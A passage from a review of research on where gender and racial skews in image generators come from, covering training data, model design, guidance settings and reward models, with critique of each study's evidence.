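| DAS scores, combined by group | 71.6% | Not tested |
| CLIP similarity | 66.2% | 33.8% |
| D-TRAK scores, combined by group | 60.9% | Not tested |
| TRAK scores, combined by group | 11.8% | Not tested |
| Unlearning the generated picture | Not tested | 4.7% |
| Guessing | 10% | 6.3% |

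Even the best method chose the wrong art style more than half the time. On CIFAR-10, combined DAS scores did about as well as unlearning the group, so combining scores for single images can work. D-TRAK identified 61% of the object classes correctly but had predicted the diversity of celebrity faces worse than chance, so success on one task is weak evidence of success on another. GUDA's main advantage is speed. It took 2 hours on CIFAR-10, while retraining took 208. The Stable Diffusion test covers only the pictures used for fine-tuning, because every retrained model started from the same web-trained model.

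Murata and colleagues did not study demographic groups and caution that doing so would require careful thought about fairness. Their method assumes that each image belongs to only one group. To adapt it to a gender skew, researchers could generate pictures of engineers with each unlearned model and count the women.

How such a study groups the training images determines which explanations it can test. Grouping them by website could show whether stock photos contribute more to the bias than news photos. Grouping them by caption could test Seshadri and colleagues' explanation that pictures captioned "female engineer" have little effect on what a model generates for the prompt "engineer". If that explanation is right, unlearning those pictures should hardly change the share of women in the images generated for that prompt.

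Any attribution method can only assign influence to the images it scores. If Stable Diffusion draws mostly male engineers because of CLIP's text encoder, which OpenAI trained on other pictures, ranking LAION images by influence will still put some of them at the top. Researchers could check for this by making the model unlearn all the LAION pictures of engineers at once. If it still drew mostly men, the remaining skew would have to come from something else, such as the encoder, pictures of people in other jobs, or the design of the generator.

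## Experiments that train different models on the same data

Researchers can train different models on the same pictures to find out what a model's design contributes to a skew. If the models then generate different mixes of people, the cause must be the models or the way each was trained. Most of these experiments use small collections of faces and no prompts, which reduces the computation needed for training and leaves out the text encoder.

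### Diffusion models and GANs on the same faces

Several experiments compare diffusion models with generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network makes pictures and a second learns to tell them from real ones. *Analyzing Bias in Diffusion-based Face Generation Models* (Perera and Patel, 2023) used two face datasets. The first, FFHQ, has 70,000 portraits from the photo site Flickr, and 55.3% of them show women. The second was the 28,760 faces in FairFace labelled Black or White, of which 57.5% were White and 51.4% were men.

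They first trained a diffusion model on each full dataset, and it exaggerated every majority they report figures for. With FFHQ, the share of women rose from 55.3% in the training data to 58% in the generated images. With FairFace, the share of men rose from 51.4% to 54%, and the share of White people rose from 57.5% to 66%.

The two gender changes are small enough to be labelling errors. Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, compared a classifier that was about 97% accurate with human labels for about 9,000 GAN-generated faces. The classifier's estimate of the gender share was off by 5% of the true value. On a share of 55%, that is 2.75 points, about as much as the changes Perera and Patel measured. Perera and Patel's gender classifiers were more than 99% accurate, but were tested only on real photographs. The rise of more than eight points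 in the share of White people is harder to explain as labelling error.

Teo and colleagues also show how to correct such errors. If a classifier recognises a fraction a of women and a fraction b of men, and it measures a share m of women, the true share is

p = (m − (1 − b)) / (a + b − 1)

A correction of this kind reduced the error from 4.98% to 0.62% of the true value.

Perera and Patel compared a diffusion model with a GAN, StyleGAN2-ADA, by training both on each of five balanced subsets, which contained 300, 700, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 images.

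| Balanced subsets | Diffusion model | GAN |
|---|---|---|
| FFHQ, equal numbers of women and men | Mostly women at 300 and 10,000 pictures, more men at 1,000, close to even at 700 and 5,000 | More men at 300 and 700, close to even above 1,000 |
| FairFace, equal numbers of women and men | More women, increasingly so with more pictures | More women at 300 and 700, close to even above 1,000 |
| FairFace, equal numbers of Black and White people | More White people, above all at 5,000 and 10,000 | Close to even at every size |
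| FFHQ, equal numbers in seven age groups | No consistent pattern | Mostly close to even, with too few people aged 11 to 20 and over 60 |

Perera and Patel conclude that GANs preserve the composition of their training data better than diffusion models do, and suggest that GANs handle variation in lighting, hair and makeup better. But on the subsets of 5,000 and 10,000 pictures, their diffusion models made much worse pictures than the GANs. On FID, a measure of the distance between real and generated pictures where lower is better, the diffusion model trained on 10,000 racially balanced faces scored 97 for White people and 89 for Black people, while the GAN scored 18 and 17. Another diffusion model of the same design, trained on 10,000 gender-balanced faces from the same dataset, scored 48 for men and 49 for women. Such a large difference between models trained on similar data suggests that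 some of the diffusion models were poorly trained. The two models with the strongest bias towards White people also had some of the worst scores.

The direction of gender bias also differs between studies. Perera and Patel's diffusion models generated too many women after training on balanced FairFace subsets, while Pal and colleagues' diffusion model, also trained on balanced FairFace data, generated too many men. The two teams used different parts of FairFace and different networks, but their conflicting results make it hard to attribute a bias toward either gender to diffusion.

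Copying is another cause of bias when datasets are very small. Perera and Patel found that diffusion models trained on few pictures reproduced some of them, certain ones more often than others. If a model trained on 150 women and 150 men keeps reproducing pictures of the same few dozen women, its output is mostly female even though its data are balanced. They saw less copying in the GANs. Copying may also explain why the diffusion models had better FID scores than the GANs when trained on 300 pictures. Web-trained generators learn from far more pictures, so copying probably contributes little to their bias.

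### The opposite ranking with more data

Zhang and colleagues, whose diffusion models copied the gender balance of CelebA almost exactly, also trained BigGAN, a GAN, on the same celebrity photographs. On average, the shares of the labelled attributes shifted considerably further from the training data with BigGAN than with their large diffusion model, although the two made pictures of similar quality. The team suggests the cause is mode collapse, a known fault of GANs in which the generator makes only a limited range of pictures that fool the network judging them.

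This comparison is fairer to diffusion because CelebA has more than 200,000 photographs and both models learned them reasonably well. But the average covers features such as bangs and pointy noses as well as gender, so it does not show that BigGAN generated the wrong number of women. Neither experiment supports the claim that one model family is generally more biased than the other.

Network size also had an effect. Zhang and colleagues trained a smaller diffusion model, with a quarter as many channels in its narrowest layer, and the attributes of its images shifted about as much as BigGAN's by the end of training. Runs of the same model from different random starting points generally converged on the same shares, so chance is an unlikely explanation. This is good evidence that a model's design can change the composition of its output while the data stay fixed. The direction of the effect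 may depend on which part of the design changes, since deeper networks exaggerated an imbalance more in an experiment with pictures of digits.

Two models can also reproduce the right number of women but not what those women are doing or wearing. *Attribute Based Interpretable Evaluation Metrics for Generative Models* (Kim, Kwon and Uh, 2023) measures pairs of attributes to detect this. The paper tests its measure on sets of 10,000 celebrity photographs with the same numbers of men, women and people in glasses. In two of the sets only men wore glasses, and in another only women did. A measure of single attributes gave nearly the same distance between the two matching sets (1.52) as between mismatched ones (1.51). The measure for the pair "men and eyeglasses" was 5.68 for the matching sets and 251.34 for the mismatched ones.

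Occupational stereotypes also link attributes, such as being male and working in engineering, so counting women across a model's whole output can miss them. Kim and colleagues compared existing generators with their training data and found that ProjectedGAN drew babies with beards and that diffusion models reproduced colours and textures less well than GANs did. Using a similar approach, *RA-ClipScore* (2026) found that StyleGAN2 matched FFHQ's attributes best and that a latent diffusion model did worse, especially on baldness. Both comparisons used CLIP to measure the attributes, and *RA-ClipScore* used models that each developer had trained with its own settings. The mismatches could therefore come from CLIP or the settings as well as from the type of model.

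### U-Nets and transformers

Diffusion models can use different types of network to predict the noise. Early versions of Stable Diffusion use a U-Net, which shrinks the noisy picture in stages and then enlarges it again. Many newer generators use a transformer, as most CLIP image encoders do. If the type of network strongly affected who appears in the images, a U-Net and a transformer should turn the same starting noise into different people.

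Different diffusion models trained on the same data mostly make similar pictures when they start from the same noise. *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) compared seven diffusion models, covering two kinds of network, trained on the small photographs in CIFAR-10. Each pair of models received the same 10,000 noise patterns and used samplers that add no further randomness. The study counted how often the two resulting pictures met a threshold for close similarity. Even the two models that agreed least met it for about 70% of the patterns. GANs did not show this agreement.

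Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, found the same with faces. They took two sets of 30,000 FFHQ portraits with no picture in common, shrank them to 32×32 pixels, and trained a U-Net and a transformer on each set. All four models generated visibly similar faces from the same noise. The faces resembled each other more than they resembled the nearest training picture, so the models had not simply memorised the same photographs.

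Much of this agreement follows from simple statistics of the data. If a network could use only additions and multiplications by fixed numbers, the best way for it to remove noise would be

D(x) = μ + Σ(Σ + σ²I)⁻¹(x − μ)

Here x is the noisy picture, μ the average training picture, Σ a table of how the pixels vary together, σ the noise level and I the identity matrix. The formula depends only on the data and the noise, not on the network, yet it predicted much of what the four models drew. When the researchers split the portraits into two sets with different averages or variation, the models agreed much less. In this setting, the data influenced the result more than the choice between U-Net and transformer.

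Neither team counted the women and men in its images. If two models generate a person of the same gender from a fraction f of noise patterns, their shares of women can differ by at most 1 − f. At 70% agreement, the shares could still differ by as much as 30 percentage points, which is a large gap. The real difference is probably much smaller, because two images can miss the similarity threshold and still show people of the same gender. The models also generated images without text prompts, so the results may not apply to prompts such as "an engineer".

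### The missing comparison

No published study seems to have trained a diffusion model and an autoregressive model on the same image-text pairs and then compared the people in their images. None seems to have done this with U-Net and transformer versions of one text-to-image model either. Therefore, no experiment has directly tested the claim that the two main types of generator learn the same social biases from the same web data.

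The nearest comparison is in *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (2026), which uses Stable Diffusion 2, built on a U-Net, and Stable Diffusion 3, built on a transformer, to classify images. Each model is given several captions, and the one that best helps it predict noise added to the image determines the classification. Both models made similar errors in tests of colour, object size and background. But they also differ in training data, scale and how they process text, and the paper leaves a test that changes only the network to future research.

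Comparisons of other finished generators have the same weakness. *Generated Bias* (Mandal, Leavy and Little, 2024) found Stable Diffusion 2 more prone to gender bias than DALL-E 2, although both are diffusion models that rely on a version of CLIP. The two models differ in their training data and in much of their design, so the result cannot be attributed to either factor.

A proper experiment would train a diffusion model and an autoregressive model on the same images and captions, with the same text encoder. Both models would have to learn the data well, because the effects of poor training could otherwise be mistaken for a difference between model types. An autoregressive model also needs an image tokenizer, and most diffusion models need a compressor. If developers used pretrained ones, each could introduce bias from the images it was trained on.

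### Balanced pictures with a biased text embedding

Researchers have isolated only one part of a prompted generator in a training experiment, the text encoder. Without such an experiment, the encoder's effect is hard to separate from that of the training images. For example, *FAIRT2V* (2026) found that CLIP's gender associations for 16 occupations correlated with who appeared in generated videos, and concluded that the text pathway is the main source of the bias. But the generators' training videos may have had the same associations.

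In *Bias Begets Bias*, Kuchlous, Li and Wang (2024) removed the gender imbalance from the pictures but not from the text. They trained a small diffusion model from scratch on pictures of nurses, philosophers and people with no stated occupation. Each group had 6,000 pictures of men and 6,000 of women, all made with Stable Diffusion. To make gender the main difference within each group, they specified the same clothes, background and hair colour for men and women, and made everyone White.

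The word embeddings for the text came from an earlier program trained on news articles. The table lists the cosine similarities between the words, followed by the share of women in the model's images.

| Word | Similarity to "man" | Similarity to "woman" | Women in training pictures | Women in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 0.255 | 0.441 | 50% | 59.6% |
| Person | 0.534 | 0.547 | 50% | 50.4% |
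| Philosopher | 0.290 | 0.176 | 50% | 44.6% |

In each case, the output leans in the same direction as the embeddings. A perfectly trained network would instead have reproduced the even split in its training images, regardless of where the embedding of "nurse" lay.

This probably happens because a network gives similar outputs for similar inputs. Each picture came with several words, such as "woman", "nurse" and "person" for a female nurse. The network therefore learned to draw only women for "woman", and it may also have drawn more women for "nurse" because the two words have nearby embeddings. Kuchlous and colleagues did not test this explanation. If it is correct, a biased encoder biases a network's outputs more when the network has learned its data imperfectly.

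The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. The images were only 64 pixels a side, and many were too poor to use. Two people discarded those without a clear person, gender or occupation, which left 109 images of nurses, 139 of people and 130 of philosophers. With 109 images, the standard error around an even gender split is 4.8 percentage points, so the split for nurses is two standard errors from even. The split for philosophers is only 1.2 standard errors from even, which could easily be chance. The difference between nurses and philosophers is more convincing, at 15 points with a standard error of 6.4.

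Discarding pictures could also have changed the shares of men and women. If the model drew male nurses less clearly than female ones, more of the men would have been discarded. The generated nurses in the training set also looked young and the philosophers old, so the groups differed in more than their embeddings. A stronger test would train a second model on the same pictures with the embeddings of "nurse" and "philosopher" exchanged. If the embeddings cause the skew, most of the philosophers this model generates should be women.

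Even if the result holds, the effect is small compared with the skew in public generators. About 40% of the nurses the model drew were male, while six public generators in an earlier audit drew no male nurses in 3,000 pictures. The experiment supports the claim that an encoder can add to a skew, but the model is small and covers only three kinds of people and two genders, so it provides little evidence of how much CLIP adds to the skew in Stable Diffusion.

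### When closeness guarantees a skew

Kuchlous and colleagues also prove a theorem about biased embeddings. It implies that if the embedding of "nurse" is close enough to that of "woman nurse", the generator will produce almost the same range of images for both prompts, with hardly any male nurses for "nurse".

The proof measures the difference between two ranges of pictures by their total variation distance, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. It rests on two assumptions:

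1. The network responds smoothly to text. If an embedding moves by a distance d, the network's output for any noisy picture changes by at most L · d, for some fixed number L.
2. The prompts "woman nurse" and "man nurse" produce clearly different pictures, with a total variation distance of at least 1 − ε. The number ε must be less than half the smallest share that counts as fair representation. If each gender should make up at least 30% of the pictures, for instance, ε must be below 0.15.

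The theorem applies if the distance between the embeddings of "nurse" and "woman nurse" is at most

ε / (L√T)

where T is the length of the denoising process. Small differences in the network's output can accumulate over that process, but by the smoothness assumption they remain small in total. The pictures for "nurse" then differ from those for "woman nurse" by at most ε. Since the latter hardly overlap with pictures of male nurses, the pictures for "nurse" must differ from those of male nurses by at least 1 − 2ε. With ε = 0.1, the pictures for "nurse" overlap by at least 90% with those for "woman nurse" and by at most 20% with those for "man nurse".

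Kuchlous and colleagues call this closeness an extremely strong requirement, and the two assumptions show how strong it is. A smooth network can only draw very different pictures for "woman nurse" and "man nurse" if their embeddings are far enough apart. By the same calculation as in the proof, they must be at least √2(1 − ε) / (L√T) apart. Dividing the first distance by the second gives

ε / (√2(1 − ε))

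For ε = 0.1 this is about 0.08, so the embedding of "nurse" would have to be nearly thirteen times closer to "woman nurse" than "man nurse" is.

Ordinary gender bias in an embedding is much weaker than the extreme bias the theorem covers. In the experiment, with word embeddings scaled to length 1, "nurse" is 1.06 from "woman" and 1.22 from "man", or about 13% closer to "woman". Kuchlous and colleagues describe an unbiased embedding as a necessary condition for balanced output, but they prove only that an extremely biased embedding rules out balance. A generator with a mildly biased encoder could still draw equal numbers of women and men if it had learned balanced data well.

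### The encoder's own training data

In the nurse experiment, the skew came from training text rather than from the model's architecture. The pictures were balanced, but the model's word embeddings caused a skew because they placed "nurse" near "woman". Nothing in the structure of a text encoder creates that association. The embeddings had it because their developers trained them on news articles, in which the words presumably appeared in similar contexts.

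The same is true of a generator that uses CLIP. When a skew enters through the encoder, it is more useful to ask whether the skew came from the generator's own image-text pairs or from the text and images used to train the encoder than to ask whether it came from architecture or data.

Researchers could separate the effects of the encoder's and the generator's training data by training four generators. They would train one encoder on ordinary web data and another of the same design on balanced data, then use each encoder to train one generator on ordinary pictures and one on balanced pictures. Comparing the four generators would show how much of the skew comes from each dataset, and whether their combined effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects. Kuchlous and colleagues tested only one of these four combinations, a biased encoder with balanced pictures.

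If the encoder's data are responsible, replacing the encoder will help only if the new one learned from less biased data. The differences between GANs and diffusion models are clearer evidence that design matters, because those models had no text encoder and learned from the same faces. However, this evidence applies only to faces generated without a prompt.

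## Changing the sampling or the tuning after pretraining

The share of men in a generator's images can change even when its pretraining data and architecture stay the same. It can depend on sampling settings, such as how closely an image should follow the prompt and how many denoising steps to take. Developers can also tune the network after pretraining or use a scoring model to choose among its images. Experiments that vary only one of these factors show how much of a skew can arise after pretraining.

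### How classifier-free guidance works

Diffusion models usually run with classifier-free guidance. During training, the program withholds the caption for some of the pictures, so the network learns to remove noise both with and without a prompt. At each sampling step, the network then makes both predictions, and the program exaggerates the difference between them:

guided prediction = ε(x, c) + w · [ε(x, c) − ε(x, ∅)]

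Here x is the noisy picture, c the prompt, ∅ an empty prompt and w the strength of guidance, with w = 0 meaning no guidance. Many programs instead use 1 + w, called the guidance scale. Stable Diffusion 1.5 has a default scale of 7.5, so w = 6.5.

In an idealised account, guidance makes the probability of each picture x proportional to

p(x | prompt)^(1+w) / p(x)^w

Pictures that are more common with the prompt than without it become more likely. For a group such as men, the formula becomes

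share of the group ∝ p(group | prompt)^(1+w) / p(group)^w

where p(group | prompt) is the group's share for this prompt without guidance, and p(group) its share among all the people the model would draw without a prompt.

Suppose that a model without guidance draws 70% men for "lawyer" and 50% men overall. With w = 2, men get 0.7³ / 0.5² = 1.372 and women get 0.3³ / 0.5² = 0.108. Men's share is then 1.372 / (1.372 + 0.108), or about 93%. The result changes a great deal with the overall share:

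| Men among all people | Men among lawyers, no guidance | Men among lawyers, w = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 93% |
| 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 80% | 70% | 44% |

Guidance exaggerates whatever distinguishes pictures for a given prompt from pictures in general. If men are as common in pictures of lawyers as in pictures in general, guidance leaves their share unchanged. If they are less common in pictures of lawyers, guidance lowers their share, even if most of the lawyers pictured are men.

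With w = 1 and an even overall split, this formula is the same as the one for the hypothetical generator in the earlier example of doctors and animals, so guidance is a real mechanism of the kind imagined there.

### How far the formula holds

The group formula assumes that male lawyers look like men in general and female lawyers like women in general, but pictures of lawyers tend to include suits and offices. The formula still works if such features set lawyers apart equally in both groups. If they set male lawyers apart more, guidance favours men more than the formula predicts.

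Real samplers also follow the idealised account only roughly. *What does guidance do?* (2024) explains that the guided predictions differ from those that would produce the idealised distribution. *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models* (2025) found a deviation at every w above zero in a related type of token-based model.

*Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact solution for a simple case in which pictures for a prompt form several clusters and pictures without a prompt form one broad cloud around the same centre. There, guidance pushes each cluster away from the centre and concentrates the output around the picture the sampler would make from zero noise. Both effects appeared in tests on large image generators, though the concentration was limited.

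Their one-dimensional solution can be applied to two well-separated groups on opposite sides of the centre. A group with share p without guidance then gets the share

Φ(√(1 + w) · Φ⁻¹(p))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For p = 70% and w = 2, this gives 82% instead of 93%. At Stable Diffusion 1.5's default, it gives 92%, while the idealised formula gives 99.8%. The two calculations agree that guidance enlarges the majority, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the model of how it works.

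### Guidance on coloured digits and faces

In *How I Met Your Bias*, Nathan Roos and colleagues trained diffusion models on data with a known skew and then varied only the sampling. One dataset contained handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. In a version with two digits, 90% or 99% of the pictures had the background colour assigned to their digit. The other contained faces, and most of the young people were women and most of the old people were men.

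Stronger guidance increased the share of generated pictures that followed the pattern. The share was lower than in the data with weak guidance and few denoising steps, and higher with strong guidance. The same trained network could therefore reduce or amplify a skew, depending on its settings.

For the faces, it is unclear at what level of guidance the model stops reducing the skew and starts amplifying it, because the paper gives two figures for the share of training faces that followed the pattern. The share is 95% in the text and appendix but 99.5% in the captions of two charts, including the one on guidance. If 97% of the generated faces followed the pattern, the model would have amplified a 95% skew but reduced a 99.5% one. The discrepancy does not affect the finding that the skew grew with guidance, and there is none for the digits.

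In a version with ten digits and ten colours, strong guidance exaggerated the bright colours of the digits 0 to 5 but removed the grey assigned to 9, even though grey was by far the most common background for that digit. Guidance pushes pictures away from the average, and grey lies at the centre of the colour range.

In *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) distinguish guidance bias from model bias. Guidance bias is the change in a group's share between a reference guidance setting and the setting in use. Model bias is the gap between the share at the reference setting and a target. They trained a model on pictures of digits, with the share of red pictures ranging from 20% to 80%. Without guidance, the model's shares were within 2 percentage points of the data. Guidance moved them further from the data, and about two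 thirds of the change came between the two lowest guidance settings.

The team also tested an older guidance method, in which a separate classifier steers the diffusion model. A classifier trained on the original colours increased the skew, while one trained on reversed colours moved the same model's shares in the opposite direction. The guidance therefore determined the direction of the change.

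### Guidance in text-to-image models

Kim and colleagues then generated faces for 33 occupations at five guidance scales. In FLUX.2, a newer relative of FLUX.1-dev, the share of women among an occupation's faces varied by an average of 15.9 percentage points across the scales. A correction that shifts the empty prompt towards one gender reduced this variation to 8.4 points. At the worst scale, the average distance from an even split fell from 44.3 to 36.0 points. Most of the skew remained, so guidance was probably not its main source.

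Raising the guidance scale increased male majorities more often than female ones in FLUX.2's images. For occupations in which most American workers are men, the model drew a larger majority of men at the high scale than at the low one in 96.2% of cases. For occupations in which most workers are women, the female majority grew in only 39.6% of cases. Each case is one occupation paired with one prompt wording.

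The idealised formula may explain this. In FLUX.2, guidance tended to raise the share of women if it started above about 63% and lower it if it started below. If 63% is also the share of women the model generates without a prompt, an occupation with 55% women is more male than that baseline. At the default scale of 4, the formula turns that 55% into 31%. When the team shifted the empty prompt towards men and changed nothing else, the threshold dropped to 50% and guidance affected the two genders more equally, which is good evidence for the explanation.

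Surprisingly, these models generate more women than men when given no prompt, even though they presumably learned from male-leaning web data. Kim and colleagues suggest that the developers may have rebalanced the data or the training. If so, this may have backfired. Adding pictures of women in general, but none of female engineers, would raise the overall share of women and make guidance push images of engineers further towards men.

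In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the break-even point was above 50% male. Rahman, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, tested this generator with three prompts. Across guidance scales, CLIP rated the lawyers as strongly masculine and the librarians as strongly feminine, while the scientists stayed near the middle. Stable results at ordinary scales fit the finding that most of the change happens at low scales. The scientists' score is hard to interpret because the prompt asked for goggles, and CLIP may have been unsure about people whose faces were partly covered.

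Pfrommer and colleagues note that developers use techniques similar to guidance in generators other than diffusion models. Guidance could therefore exaggerate the same stereotype in both a diffusion model and an autoregressive model.

### Sampling steps and added noise

Roos's team also gave Stable Diffusion 2.1 the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer" and varied the number of denoising steps. The share of men rose from 94.9% at 6 steps to 98.7% at 250. Each setting had at least 650 usable pictures, which puts the standard error below one percentage point, so chance is very unlikely to explain the increase.

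Pictures made in very few steps are less clear, so the labelling program might have mistaken some men for women. The gender labels stayed reliable when the team added noise to real faces, but blurred generated faces may cause different errors. The team had no baseline for lawyers from the training data, so the result shows that the skew changed, but not whether the model amplified the skew in its data.

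With the digits, adding more fresh noise at each sampling step made the colours follow the pattern more often, although the team had expected randomness to produce more unusual pictures. The noise mattered only in the middle of the process. Early on, the picture was too noisy for the colour to be settled, and near the end the colour was already fixed.

They offer two explanations for these results:

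- With few steps, numerical errors may divert some pictures from the common pattern early on, before later steps make them look realistic.
- Fresh noise may move a picture from one possible outcome to another, and more often towards the common outcome simply because more paths lead there.

The effect is well supported, but its cause is still uncertain because neither explanation fits all the results. With the digits, the number of steps had no effect unless the sampler added fresh noise, although using few steps causes numerical errors either way. With Stable Diffusion, more steps increased the skew even when the sampler added no noise.

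### Which settings show what a model learned

If the same network produces 5% or 1% women depending on the number of sampling steps, it is unclear which figure reflects what it learned. Roos and colleagues argue for the figure from a very large number of steps, because the sampler then follows the denoising equations almost exactly.

Training teaches the network to predict noise with and without a prompt. Guidance combines the two predictions in a way that exaggerates the prompt's effect, and the network is never trained to reproduce that combination. The best estimate of what a model learned is therefore its output with many sampling steps and no guidance. By this measure, the digit model in *Stay Fair!* learned its data almost perfectly.

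This estimate is difficult to obtain for text-to-image models because unguided pictures are often very poor. Kim and colleagues left out the lowest guidance scales for two of their three generators for this reason. The estimate also describes pictures that hardly any user sees. An audit of a product's possible harm should use its normal settings, while a study of where the bias came from should also vary them. Stable Diffusion normally runs with guidance, so some of the amplification in earlier comparisons with LAION may come from the sampler.

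Changing the sampler can also reduce a skew. In *Minority-Focused Text-to-Image Generation via Prompt Optimization*, Um and Ye (2024) attribute generators' tendency to produce typical images to guided samplers. They built a sampler that favours unlikely images and report that it often counteracted demographic bias.

### Bias in reward models

A reward model scores a picture, usually for how well it matches a prompt or how much people would like it. Developers use these scores to tune generators, to choose the best of several pictures and to compare finished models. If the scores slightly favor men, the share of men in the pictures can rise. Suppose a generator draws 70% men for "lawyer" and a program keeps the higher-scoring of two pictures. Both pictures show men in 49% of pairs, and one shows a man and the other a woman in 42%. If the picture of the man scores higher in 60% of the mixed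 pairs, the share of men rises to 0.49 + 0.42 × 0.6, or about 74%. If it always scores higher, the share rises to 91%.

*Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) audited six scoring models. PickScore, ImageReward and HPS were trained on people's preferences among generated images. CLIP and VQAScore measure how well an image matches a text, and the LAION aesthetic predictor rates only how an image looks.

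In the first part of the audit, the researchers left three generators' weights unchanged and repeatedly adjusted the starting noise to raise a picture's score. To start from a varied set of people, they searched for noise that produced, for example, an Asian female doctor from a prompt that mentioned only a doctor. They then optimised the noise for up to 100 rounds and used CLIP to compare the people pictured with photographs of people who had stated their own race and gender.

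| Score to maximise | Non-White people classified as White afterwards |
|---|---|
| HPS | 89.2% |
| ImageReward | 76.1% |
| CLIP | 36.2% |

People initially classified as White almost always stayed White. ImageReward also turned more than 39% of the women into men, by the same classification. In full-body pictures, PickScore raised the share that a classifier flagged as unsuitable for work by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men.

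Part of the shift towards White people could come from the generators. The search had found unusual starting noise, so almost any adjustment might move a picture back towards the generator's usual output for "doctor". However, when the researchers minimised the scores instead, pictures of Black, Latino and Asian people kept their classification more often, which suggests that the scores influenced the direction of the shift. The percentages can't be used to rank the reward models by bias, because the team weighted HPS at 5 and CLIP at 0.01 to allow for their different scales.

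The second part needed no optimisation. The researchers scored sets of pictures that differed mainly in the race or gender of the person, and fitted a regression:

score = β₀ + β₁ (race) + β₂ (gender) + β₃ (race × gender) + error

The largest gender differences were mostly for prompts about occupations. The scores tended to favour the gender that held most of the jobs in an occupation, according to American employment figures. The only exceptions were a substantial number of female-dominated jobs for which the scores still favoured men. HPS and ImageReward ranked White people highest even for unflattering words such as "dishonest".

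### Testing scores on generated and real faces

*Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (Xu, 2026) gives a reason to be cautious about such tests. Xu lightened and darkened only the skin in 54 generated pictures and 210 real photographs. In the generated pictures, the LAION aesthetic predictor clearly scored darker skin higher. In the photographs, it scored lighter skin higher, but by a much smaller margin, and mainly penalised any change from the original.

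HPS also gave higher scores to generated pictures with darker skin, although Abdel Magid and colleagues found that it ranked White people highest. These results need not conflict, because changing skin lightness doesn't change a person's hair or features. Xu says the experiment neither confirms nor refutes the findings about race.

The difference between generated and real faces matters most when developers use a score to filter web photographs. Reward models score generated pictures during tuning, so a bias that appears only on such pictures can still affect the generator.

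### Preference data as a second source

Reward models are trained on people's judgments of pictures rather than the web image-text pairs used in pretraining. For PickScore, visitors to a web app typed prompts and chose the generated picture they preferred. For ImageReward, annotators rated pictures on how well they matched the prompt, on realism and on harmlessness, then ranked them. For HPS, a language model edited the prompts, partly to remove bias, and annotators then ranked pictures from ten generators, putting quality ahead of the match to the prompt. If these people preferred certain faces, their choices could skew even a generator pretrained on balanced web data.

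*Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) found that the preference models PickScore, MPS and two versions of HPS gave higher scores to more attractive faces. ImageReward favored them less, which the paper tentatively attributes to rating instructions that put less emphasis on personal taste. If that is right, the wording of instructions to annotators can influence which faces a tuned generator produces.

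The second source isn't completely independent of the first. PickScore and HPS both started as CLIP models trained on image-text pairs from the web, and the pictures that people ranked came from generators trained on such pairs. If nearly all the pictures of engineers showed men, annotators could rarely choose a picture of a woman. The LAION aesthetic predictor also links the two stages, because developers have used it both to select pretraining pictures and, as Taylor and colleagues note, to evaluate generated ones.

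*Bias at the End of the Score* optimised individual pictures rather than tuning a generator, so its percentages don't measure the effect of post-training. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025) comes closer. It studies tuned video generators and traces gender and ethnicity biases from preference datasets into reward models. The direct test for image generators would compare the same model before and after tuning, with the same prompts, starting noise and guidance.

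## Finding where bias sits inside a model

Researchers can also examine a trained generator's activations, the numbers that each part of the network computes as it turns a prompt into a picture. They can compare the activations for different prompts, train a small program to predict the gender of the person pictured from them, or change them and see who appears in the picture. These studies can find a part of the network that carries a skew, which helps in correcting it, but they are less useful for explaining how the skew got there.

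### Following gender words through Stable Diffusion

In *Stable Diffusion Exposed*, Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2023) traced the effect of gender words from the prompt to the finished image. They took captions containing "person" or "people" and replaced that word with "woman" or "women" in one copy and "man" or "men" in another. They generated images from all three versions, starting from the same noise, and measured at each stage whether the neutral version was closer to the female or the male one. The table shows average cosine similarities for 418 captions from Google Conceptual Captions.

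| Generator | Stage | Neutral and female | Neutral and male |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Text embedding | 0.909 | 0.931 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Grid after denoising | 0.770 | 0.798 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Picture, compared with CLIP | 0.794 | 0.808 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | Text embedding | 0.980 | 0.982 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | Grid after denoising | 0.767 | 0.790 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | Picture, compared with CLIP | 0.797 | 0.817 |

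The neutral version was closer to the male one at every stage. Wu and colleagues conclude that the bias originates in the text embedding and persists from there. But the bias appearing there first doesn't prove that it causes the bias in later stages. The two generators use different text encoders, and their gaps in the text embeddings are 0.022 and 0.002, yet their gaps after denoising are nearly the same, at 0.028 and 0.023. This hints that something besides the encoder contributes, but only weakly, because similarities from different encoders are not on a common scale.

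Gender words also changed what surrounded the person. Objects named in the prompt mostly appeared equally often for women and men, but objects the generator added by itself did not. On a scale from 0 (only with female prompts) to 1 (only with male prompts), "child" scored 0.31 in Stable Diffusion 2.0 and "baseball team" scored 0.91.

Mandal and colleagues tried to separate the text encoder's bias from what the diffusion stage adds. They measured how strongly CLIP associated a job with one gender, separately in text and in generated pictures, and treated the difference as the diffusion stage's contribution. In Stable Diffusion 2, this difference was 0.00 to 0.02 for five jobs stereotyped as male and 0.02 to 0.09 for five stereotyped as female. However, their formula drops the sign of the difference, so a diffusion stage that weakened a bias would also get a positive score. Similarity scores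 between two pictures also tend to differ in size from those between two texts, regardless of bias.

### Sparse features for gender, age and race

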